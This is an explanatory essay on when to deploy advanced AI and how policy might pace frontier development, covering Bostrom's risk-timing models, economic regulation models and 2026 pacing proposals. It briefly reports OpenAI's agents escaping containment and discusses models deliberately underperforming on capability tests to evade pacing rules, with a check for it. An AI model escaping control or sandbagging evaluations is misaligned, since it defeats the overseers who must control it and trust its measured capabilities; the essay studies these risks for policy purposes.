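At a 3% discount rate, a year of life in the 25th century is worth almost nothing today, so most of the 1,400 years count for very little. This more than halves the highest acceptable risk. Discounting normally favours waiting, but it can favour speed if life after AI would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

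How good life would be after advanced AI has a limited effect on how long people would want to delay it. Even if life after AI were 10,000 times better, they would still want to wait as long as safety research raised their chance of reaching it by more than the risk of dying during the wait lowered it.

Diminishing value means that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would live 1,390. As Bostrom points out, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His main figure for how fast the value diminishes comes from health economists' studies of how people value length of life. The people in those studies had no experience of living for centuries, so applying the figure to a 1,400-year life is a big extrapolation.

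In these models, the best time to launch can still carry a high risk. In the last row of the table, someone who starts with a 50% risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone. With safety progress of 50% a year, the risk at launch would be 4.2%.

### Who gains from an early launch?

The best launch date for advanced AI differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease may not live through a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if an early launch goes badly. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore generally prefer an earlier launch than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

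Bostrom considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, the old have already had a full life and the young have the most to lose, so the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people seem to reject it too. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

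The argument for launching early to help the worse off depends on who gets the treatments. If poor countries received them 20 years after rich ones, many of the sickest people alive today would share the danger of an early launch but die before the treatments reached them. Bostrom's paper does not address most questions about how countries would share the gains.

### Hurry first, then pause

Safety research may speed up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can test it and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore treats the time before developers can build the AI separately from a pause between building it and deploying it widely.

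In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. A 50% risk would fall to 35% after 0.3 years and to 26% after 1.3 years. In the model, the best time to launch is then, because another five years would only reduce the risk to about 20%. The best pause would be 0.3 years for a starting risk of 5% and 6.3 years for a starting risk of 80%.

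If safety research reduces the risk by only 5% a year before the AI exists, researchers would need seven years to make the progress they could make in the first four months of the pause. So if the AI were five years away and the risk were 20%, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this strategy of developing the AI quickly and then pausing before launch.

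The advice depends on a burst of safety progress, and Bostrom assumed the size of that burst. It also requires developers to keep a very capable AI under control while they study it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that some of the danger arises before deployment. Gan argues that later research may be more productive, but that a late pause leaves the earlier stages unprotected. Someone who expects much of the danger to come from building and testing the AI has a reason to favor slowing down sooner.

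Developers also have to be willing to pause at the right time. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, which limits how long it could pause alone. If near-superintelligent AI doubled the death rate, for example by spreading bioweapons, the best pause at a 20% starting risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause again, or push the work to less careful developers. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterward.

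A fixed pause may also be worse than one that depends on what researchers find. In another of Bostrom's models, developers are initially unsure whether the risk is 1%, 99% or somewhere in between, and run a safety test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety research stays productive for longer, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, because developers launch sooner when a system looks safe.

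### Did Bostrom say that a 97% risk is acceptable?

Bostrom's paper drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that it counts only people alive today and measures their well-being while ignoring most of what they want. He expects that an average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

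People's wish for humanity to continue could substantially lower the risk worth taking. With a 3% discount rate, the highest risk worth taking to have AI rather than never have it would fall from 44% to 28% if people counted the end of humanity as a further loss as bad as losing the rest of their present lives. Bostrom argues that old people's concern for the young roughly cancels out young people's concern for the old, but that argument doesn't cover concern for humanity's survival.

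Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, defending a modest claim when challenged while readers take away a bolder one. The modest claim is that certain assumptions lead to certain launch dates, and the bolder one is that the world should hurry. Commenters on the paper made the same complaint. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the focus on existing people all things considered, but that it is worth working out what one part of a more complex morality implies. He had put the restriction in the paper's title and stated in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But in the abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", which a busy policymaker could easily read as advice. The complaint is partly justified as a criticism of how Bostrom presents his results, but it doesn't show that the calculations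 are wrong.

One commenter argued that the 97% figure commits Bostrom to a monstrous conclusion. Because a footnote in the paper allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of people who die, the simple model would also justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter considered a 97% chance of extinction even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

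Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't address the point that extinction leaves no survivors. How much the absence of survivors matters depends on whether people who don't yet exist should count.

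The same commenter worried that the launch would be postponed forever, because a model that gives a three-year wait today might give another three years when run again next year. The wait would shrink as long as safety research was making progress, because the launch point is a level of risk. After a year of progress, the remaining wait would be two years.

Another commenter pointed out that AI could do worse than kill people, such as trap them in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes. If 10% of launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable extinction risk would drop from 97% to 77%.

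Another criticism was that Bostrom gives too little attention to extending life without superintelligence. He does model the case where medicine cuts the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. In his first scenario, this would raise the best pause at a 50% starting risk from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. More funding for research on ageing would be a good way to reduce deaths during a long delay, and Bostrom agreed in the comments that progress in this research would lengthen the best timeline.

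### If humanity's survival is the goal

In 2021 Binder published a simpler model of when to deploy a superintelligent system. It asks how to give humanity the best chance of surviving, so ordinary deaths don't count. Each year of waiting carries a background risk that something else, such as nuclear war or a bioweapon, destroys humanity before AI can help to prevent it. The chance of success is

(chance of surviving until deployment) × (1 − risk from deploying the AI).

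Waiting another month improves humanity's chance of survival if it raises the chance of surviving the AI by a larger percentage than it lowers the chance of surviving until the AI is launched. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and the AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the AI's risk by more than about 0.007 percentage points. At the same 20% risk, the break-even calculation for existing lives requires a reduction of about 0.05 points, seven times as much. In Gan's version of Binder's condition, the value of a month's delay also depends on how much computing power developers give to safety research during the pause.

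Binder's condition has nearly the same form as Bostrom's, but uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction instead of a person's yearly risk of death. If safety research cuts the AI's risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when that risk reaches about 1% under Binder's model and 18.6% under Bostrom's basic model. Falling from 20% to 1% would take about 29 years. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival should therefore be willing to wait far longer than someone who cares only about people alive today, even if they agree on all the facts.

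A higher background risk makes waiting less attractive. If it were 1% a year, Binder's rule would recommend launching at about 9%. If the background risk never fell to zero, humanity would eventually go extinct without AI, so even a very dangerous launch would at some point be better than never launching.

### When faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole. Faster development reduces state risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. Stopping at such a level forever makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

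But faster growth can raise step risk if developing several technologies at once makes each of them more dangerous, for instance because inspectors can't keep up. The invented figures in this table assume that doubling the speed halves state risk and doubles step risk.

| Speed of development | State risk | Step risk | Cumulative hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the normal speed | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
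| Normal | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Twice as fast | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Four times as fast | 0.025 | 0.08 | 0.105 |

The safest speed here is a little over twice the normal one. According to a passage from the revised paper, quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), this kind of trade-off can make the safest growth rate finite, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely, but that doesn't follow. In the table, slowing from four times the normal speed to twice makes the world safer. The effect of slowing down depends on whether development is currently faster or slower than the safest speed.

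Growth can also reduce risk because richer people are more willing to give up consumption for safety measures such as regulation, monitoring and bans on dangerous methods. The yearly risk rises with new technology, then falls as safety spending catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, the measure of risk aversion, is above 1, so that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

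In their simulation, the risk today is 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Getting AI ten years sooner could easily change the risk by more than that in either direction, so a fairly small effect of AI itself could outweigh the general benefit of growth.

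The result also assumes that safety measures keep up with other technology. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while the rest of technology speeds up. Humanity then has some chance of survival if growth is slower, but none if it is fast enough. This example is closer to the worry about frontier AI than their main model is, because companies could make AI much more capable without learning how to control it any sooner.

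Wealth also helps only if people recognise the danger and can still act on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if an AI's values are locked in before people realise that economic growth is making extinction more likely, society may underestimate the risk and never take protective measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't treat their results as a case against regulating dangerous technology. In their model, growth lowers the risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

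## What should policy do while the danger is still uncertain?

Most models of when to launch AI start from a known risk that safety research gradually reduces. But a government may not know whether there is a serious danger. Waiting can then have a second benefit, because people may learn more about the danger before they have to decide.

Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth $10 billion a year for two years. There is a 15% chance that it would also do $50 billion of damage in each year of use. Once people start using it, they can't stop. By the end of the first year, researchers will know whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

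If people adopt the technology at once, the expected gain is 10 − 0.15 × 50 = $2.5 billion a year, or $5 billion over the two years. If they wait, they gain nothing in the first year and have an 85% chance of gaining $10 billion in the second, for an expected gain of $8.5 billion. Waiting is better by $3.5 billion, even though the technology is worth having on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value".

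More generally, let b be the yearly benefit, d the yearly damage if the technology is harmful, and p the chance that it is. Adopting now is worth 2(b − pd) and waiting is worth (1 − p)b, so waiting pays when

p > b / (2d − b).

In the example, that means a risk above 10/90, or about 11%. Someone who had to choose between adopting now and never adopting would accept a risk of up to b/d, or 20%. Between 11% and 20%, adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting a year first is better still.

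The answer changes if people can stop using the technology, because they could then adopt it at once and drop it after a year if it turned out to be harmful. That would be worth $2.5 billion + $8.5 billion = $11 billion, more than waiting is worth. The answer also changes if researchers can't discover the harm until people use the technology. Economists who study AI regulation disagree largely because they make different assumptions about these two points.

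### When people can't undo the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, the damage will grow with its capabilities, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without evidence of harm makes harm less likely, so more sectors should adopt the technology, starting with those where it could do the least damage.

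In their numerical example, the chance of harm starts at 20%. If the technology is harmful, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. It would then cost each sector using the technology between one and five times what the technology produces there, and each sector would have a 50% chance of being unable to stop using the technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table shows what their formula implies for two versions of the new technology.

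| Years without harm | Remaining chance of harm | Sectors that should have adopted, if the technology improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have adopted, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly for most of this period, for two reasons. First, its damage would also grow faster. At the 4% discount rate in the example, the present value of permanent damage is about 71 times its first-year amount if the damage grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. Second, when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of it.

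That jump from 71 to 500 is a good reason to distrust the 60-year figure. The model works only if the technology improves more slowly than the discount rate, so it doesn't apply to the 10% growth that Jones considered. The paradox also disappears if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, in which case faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The argument for gradual adoption is more robust because it assumes only that the harm would be irreversible and that people could learn about it in time.

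Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies adopt the technology too early when other people bear part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if the government sets a different rate for each sector. A single rate can slow adoption but can't change which sectors adopt the technology first. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax might deter hospitals before it deterred those companies. If sector-specific taxes are impractical, they suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

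All of these policies slow diffusion. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate no matter how few people use it, and it does no damage in sectors that haven't adopted it. We can therefore learn little from the model about a system that becomes dangerous while its developer is still building it.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that the chance of discovering a harm depends on how widely people use the technology. In this model, if half of the potential users adopt a harmful technology in the first year, there is a 50% chance of discovering the harm, and if nobody adopts it, there is no chance.

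The next table applies both assumptions to the two-year example and shows how much first-year use is best.

| | Time alone reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop using it | Full use up to a 20% risk | Full use up to a 33% risk |
| People can't stop using it | Full use up to an 11% risk | Full use up to an 11% risk, partial use up to about 23% |

The 33% is surprising, because above 20% the technology does more harm than good on average. At a 30% risk, people should expect to lose $5 billion in the first year. But they would learn from that year whether the technology was safe, and a 70% chance of gaining $10 billion in the second year is worth $7 billion, which more than makes up for the expected loss.

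If people can't stop using the technology once they adopt it, there are reasons for both caution and speed. At a 15% risk, the best choice is for about 71% of potential users to adopt it in the first year, which is worth $5.5 billion. Starting with a small trial could be much better if the trial revealed more than its size suggests. If a trial with 10% of users had a 90% chance of exposing the harm, starting with it would be worth $7.6 billion, close to the $8.5 billion from waiting when time alone reveals everything.

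Gans points out that laboratory tests can reveal a system's direct effects but may miss what happens once millions of people change their behaviour in response. For example, generative AI might make school assessment harder and demotivate students, but also give them new ways to learn. Developers could not measure these effects by testing a chatbot before release.

The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risk. In Gans's model, people discover the harm by suffering a year of damage, and then they stop. They couldn't do that if the first clear sign of danger were an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody could shut down. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Early release may well be the quickest way to learn about harms like these.

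Developers can also learn a lot from running a model without releasing it. OpenAI learned of one danger when its agents escaped in July, before it had sold the model to anyone, but the escape did harm. A trial of a frontier model is very useful when it is both revealing and well contained, but this one was not well contained.

### A speed limit that moves

People may learn about AI both by using it and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a company can raise the level of a technology but can't lower it. The company and the regulator learn more as the level rises and as time passes. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, who can't tell how much more the company knows. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear much of the harm or because the company receives an outsized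 share of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information. The company may go up to that limit but no further, and it pays no tax below it. When the regulator learns something new, it updates the limit for the next period.

They prove that no other system of taxes, subsidies or caps gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever extra information the company has and however much it likes risk. The proof has two main steps:

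1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator could then do no better than to follow its own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan achieves.
2. If the company does know more, the limit lets it depart from the plan only by going more slowly. A company that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when society would also want it to. The result is therefore at least as good as the regulator's plan.

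A fixed cap does worse because it doesn't change with what people learn. In the two-year example where time reveals the harm, a permanent ban is worth nothing and permanent permission is worth $5 billion. A one-year ban that ends automatically is worth only $2.5 billion if companies then use the technology regardless of what researchers have found. An adaptive limit, which allows the technology in the second year only if it is safe, is worth $8.5 billion. So a delay can be worse than no limit if nobody acts on the evidence that arrives in the meantime.

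A tax sets the wrong limit on risk when the regulator misjudges how much of the damage a company would bear. Suppose the next step in developing a technology would bring $1 billion if it is safe and do $50 billion of damage if it isn't. Society should take the step if the risk is below about 2%. A company that bears a tenth of the damage would take it at any risk up to 17%, but a tax of $880 million on the step would lower that limit to 2%. If the company bears only a fiftieth of the damage, it would still go ahead at risks of up to 6% under the same tax. If it bears half, it would not take the step at risks between about 0.5% and 2%, even though society should.

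The losses from a tax can also build up. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) found that under a constant tax on research, these losses can grow without bound. In the worst case, the company keeps receiving mildly reassuring evidence, such as another month without an accident, and each piece is just enough to keep it going when society would want it to stop. A hard limit prevents the company from continuing indefinitely on weak evidence.

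In the 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a government can't easily bind its successors. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the result still holds when a slower pace gives people time to make the technology safer as well as to learn about it.

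But a poorly informed regulator could follow the best possible rule and still do badly, because the theorem's guarantee compares the speed limit only with what a regulator could achieve using its own information. Suppose the regulator thinks the step above carries a 1% risk and permits it, while the company knows that the risk is 10%. If the company bears a tenth of the damage, it will go ahead, and society should expect to lose about $4 billion.

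The model also has a single company, no foreign rivals, and a level of technology that the regulator can measure and cap. Even measuring that level would be difficult. Epoch AI's index, for instance, is too imprecise to show whether a company was two months over the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them. The speed limits Amodei has proposed for frontier AI would require answers to these questions.

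### Can preparation avoid the trade-off?

Even the best speed limit gives up some progress. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments can prepare for dangerous AI without giving up much at all. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Their case rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
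2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight will take years, so governments can't wait until the technology arrives.

In the two-year example, adopting the technology at once is worth $5 billion if people can't stop using it and $11 billion if they can. Suppose the government has a chance q of discovering the harm by the end of the first year and getting people to stop. Adopting at once is then worth 5 + 6q billion dollars, which is more than waiting is worth when q is above 58%. Better preparation is attractive because it raises q without delaying adoption.

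Winter and Bullock recommend many measures to give governments better information and improve their ability to use it. The table lists the main measures and how each might still hold back innovation.

| Measure | What the government gains | How it could slow innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and transparency rules | Earlier knowledge of dangerous models | Companies may have to reveal trade secrets |
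| Audits | A check on what companies report | Auditors take up the time of safety and engineering staff |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings from inside companies | Some employees may bring baseless lawsuits |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Rules that keep up with technology | Companies can't be sure which rules will apply to them |
| Government testing of models | Independent evidence and practice at testing | A release may have to wait for results |
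| Security standards for AI models | Less danger that a rival or criminal steals one | Tight security can slow research |
| Hiring more AI experts | Staff who can act in an emergency | The experts may come from companies or safety groups |
| Keeping state laws until federal rules replace them | Some oversight in the meantime | Companies may face conflicting rules |

Winter and Bullock expect all of this to have a "negligible" effect on innovation. This seems plausible for some measures. An abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. A law that forbids companies to fire someone for warning the government about a serious danger shouldn't delay any model. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are somewhat more burdensome, but some leading AI companies have asked for them.

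Government testing is harder to classify because how much it slows innovation depends on when the tests take place and what happens if a model fails. The slowdown can be very small or, as with GPT-5.6, fairly large.

The "radical" part is that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation. Winter and Bullock argue that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the spending a thousand times over, but whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a programme has a 5% chance of lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points. In the United States, it would save an expected 1,650 lives, worth $16.5 billion at $10 million each. The programme would be well worth funding at $1 billion, but not at $20 billion. Governments should spend far more on preparation than they do, but they still have to choose between programmes.

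### Twenty-three recommendations

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a similar approach to the automation of AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, respond to the July letter from employees of frontier AI companies. They find good evidence that AI is taking over more of the research, but much less evidence about how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. They therefore look for "low-regret" policies, which would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small.

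Each policy they propose has to meet five criteria. It should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful even if automated research never becomes dangerous. It should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse. They make 23 recommendations, three of which illustrate the approach.

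- **A stronger testing centre.** Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. The centre could also place staff inside frontier companies.
- **Ways to check an agreement.** Companies and the government would develop tools for monitoring data centres. For instance, a device could record a centre's power use and infer what kind of work its chips are doing, without revealing company secrets. By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on such tools.
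- **An early-warning network for disease.** The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would spend $80 million a year on genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, hospitals and wastewater, to detect new pathogens sooner.

The disease network best fits the low-regret label because it would also help against natural pandemics. If each life is valued at $10 million, the network pays for itself by saving eight lives a year. The monitoring tools are a bigger gamble because they may never be used, but without them a government that wanted to limit one dangerous kind of research might have to shut down whole data centres. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes the recommendations as giving countries more options. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the policies would affect.

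The Institute for Progress also sets out what "pacing" should mean if it becomes necessary. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to diffusion and defence. Diffusion includes serving customers and building new applications. Defence includes making models safer and helping society withstand attacks, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in widely used software.

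Widening access to existing models while delaying stronger ones could leave many people better off. A hospital might gain more from cheap access to an existing model than from a slightly better model that its developer keeps for internal research. But the plan still involves a trade-off, because it reduces one kind of progress to increase another. Anyone waiting for a cure that only stronger models could find would be worse off, because those models would arrive later.

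Pacing could slow innovation even if, as Fist and Khan suggest is possible, AI still improved faster than it does today. The right comparison is with how fast AI would advance without pacing. If automated research would make AI advance four times as fast as now, and the government held it to twice as fast, each new level of capability would take twice as long to reach. The 23 preparations may slow innovation very little, but using some of the options they create could slow it a lot.

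### Burdens, powers and time

A light rule may also become more burdensome over time. Suppose a reporting law causes no delay by itself but has a 10% chance of growing into a licensing system that delays models by six months. Its expected delay is 0.6 months, slightly more than that of the reporting rule in the invented table of six policies. Winter and Bullock argue against regulating too early because regulatory systems are harder to undo than people expect, and that warning applies to their own proposals too. An expiry date would help, because lawmakers would have to decide again once they knew more.

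Lack of preparation can also lead to heavy rules, such as the June export controls on Fable 5. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the government might not have imposed them if software had been more secure and experts had been able to fix new weaknesses quickly. They also mention a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example of the crude measures politicians may turn to under pressure. Policymakers therefore have to weigh the chance that a small rule will grow against the chance that a worse one will be written in a hurry, and nobody has good estimates of either.

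The danger of misuse is more troubling. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. They point out that a government might need to take the same actions in a real AI emergency. Because of this danger, they leave expanded emergency powers off their list and prefer measures that are harder to abuse, such as testing and hiring. They also want governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

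That is a sensible precaution, but it limits what preparation can achieve. In the two-year example, a government that discovers the harm but can't make anyone stop gains nothing from the discovery, so adopting the technology at once is still worth only $5 billion. Excellent tests and well-paid experts raise q only if somebody has the legal power to act on their findings. Legislators could grant a narrow power in advance, tied to specific test results and subject to quick court review, though even a narrow power can be abused.

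Preparation also takes time, and there may not be much. In August the Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. One of its proposals, a national programme to repair open-source software with AI, would take three years. The Institute also considers a scenario in which automated research produces jumps in capability as large as the one to Mythos every week or every day. No agency could hire staff, test each model and write new rules at that speed.

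Recent measurements make the problem look worse. The Institute relied on an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. By November, METR's estimate was about 3.6 months. If AI improves faster than a government can learn about it, q falls, and in the two-year example waiting becomes the better choice once q drops below 58%. Preparation can replace delay only while the government keeps up with the technology, and if it falls behind, a speed limit may give the preparations time to work.

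### Should the United States extend its lead?

Seven of the 23 recommendations aim to extend the US lead in AI. American companies have access to about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and their models are about eight months ahead. Fist and colleagues think the lead could grow to more than two years. Tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones could add about another seven months. A longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations.

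A commenter on the first of the Institute's two blog posts objected that this contradicts the rest of the plan, since keeping a lead would presumably mean continuing to race on frontier models. The objection is strongest against the recommendations for more electricity and faster data centre construction, which would help American companies build stronger AI sooner. It is weaker against export controls and protection from theft, which lengthen the lead by holding rivals back.

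But export controls conflict with the Institute's criteria in another way. A country with a hundredth of the computing power can't run as many AI systems in its hospitals and factories, so the controls would slow the diffusion of existing AI in China. They are low-regret only for someone who gives little weight to that loss. They could also make China less willing to join the agreements that the monitoring tools are meant to support.

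A two-year lead would let American companies pause for 16 months longer than an eight-month lead would before a rival caught up. Those extra months reduce risk only if the companies slow down and use them for safety research. The Institute for Progress wants the government to draw up guidelines for doing so, but it doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to following them, so a company with a two-year lead could still use all of it to build stronger models.

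## What would the proposals to slow frontier AI buy, and at what cost?

In 2026, employees of AI companies, Anthropic's chief executive and the White House each backed a plan to make frontier AI development safer. The plans differ greatly in how much they would slow development.

| Proposal | What it asks for | Delay it would cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter (July) | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research | None by itself |
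| Amodei's first essay (September) | Outside evaluators inside each company, limits agreed among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian states | Depends on the limits |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September) | Internal safety controls, a team to run them, outside audits and board oversight, all voluntary | Almost none |
| Amodei's second essay (November) | A law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing | Depends on the law |

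The letter asks only for the ability to slow down later. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* contrasts it with Senator Bernie Sanders's demand that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development at once. Sanders reminded them that their companies had promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. The letter's benefit is option value, since a government that already has the tools to slow development can use them if the danger turns out to be real.

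Companies commit to less under the Accord. The leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed it, along with OpenAI's president. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but a company that dropped its outside auditor would break no law. The companies already follow several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The Accord can lower the risk only if it gets them to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was "a start".

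In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had escaped. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Without such evaluators, nobody could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though the evaluators don't slow development themselves.

Amodei went further in his November essay, disclosing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and to work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le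 développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) explains that Amodei wants Congress to require similar delays from every competitor. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The frontier advances 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. Even if advanced AI would prevent every death, delaying the whole frontier by six weeks would save more existing lives than it lost if it lowered extinction risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Delaying one company would do less harm and less good, because its competitors would keep training.

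### Four ways to pace a company

Neither essay gives a number for how fast AI should advance. The AI Futures Project offered numbers in a set of proposals that Lifland and colleagues put together in about a week after the letter came out. They describe four options, which they call tentative.

The simplest proposal is a pause, in which the government would make companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors could enforce this fairly easily because any training run would break the rule. A company could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

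A more flexible rule would require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses, such as 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies could cheat by labeling capability research as safety research, and even an honest auditor would struggle to tell the two apart. To discourage this, the rule would also require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions, so a company that cheated would be funding research its competitors could use.

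A disadvantage of publication is that researchers may avoid testing safety methods on a company's best models if the results would reveal how those models work. Lifland and colleagues would start with a 5% safety minimum and raise it once the publication rules worked. A company could get around the customer minimum by selling computing power to a friendly firm, having it generate training data, and buying the data back. To prevent this, the proposal would require companies to agree not to buy such data or train on what their customers do.

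The government would adjust the percentages as it measured how capable the models were. That would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on tests. Evaluators could check for this by briefly training a model on the tested tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

Another option is a nine-month lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much weaker version, about a twentieth as long. The lag has the biggest effect when AI is improving fastest, so someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to do little harm. The public may also get a model before the company's own researchers can use it for AI research. To enforce the rule, auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. Any exemption for safety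 research would bring back the labelling problem.

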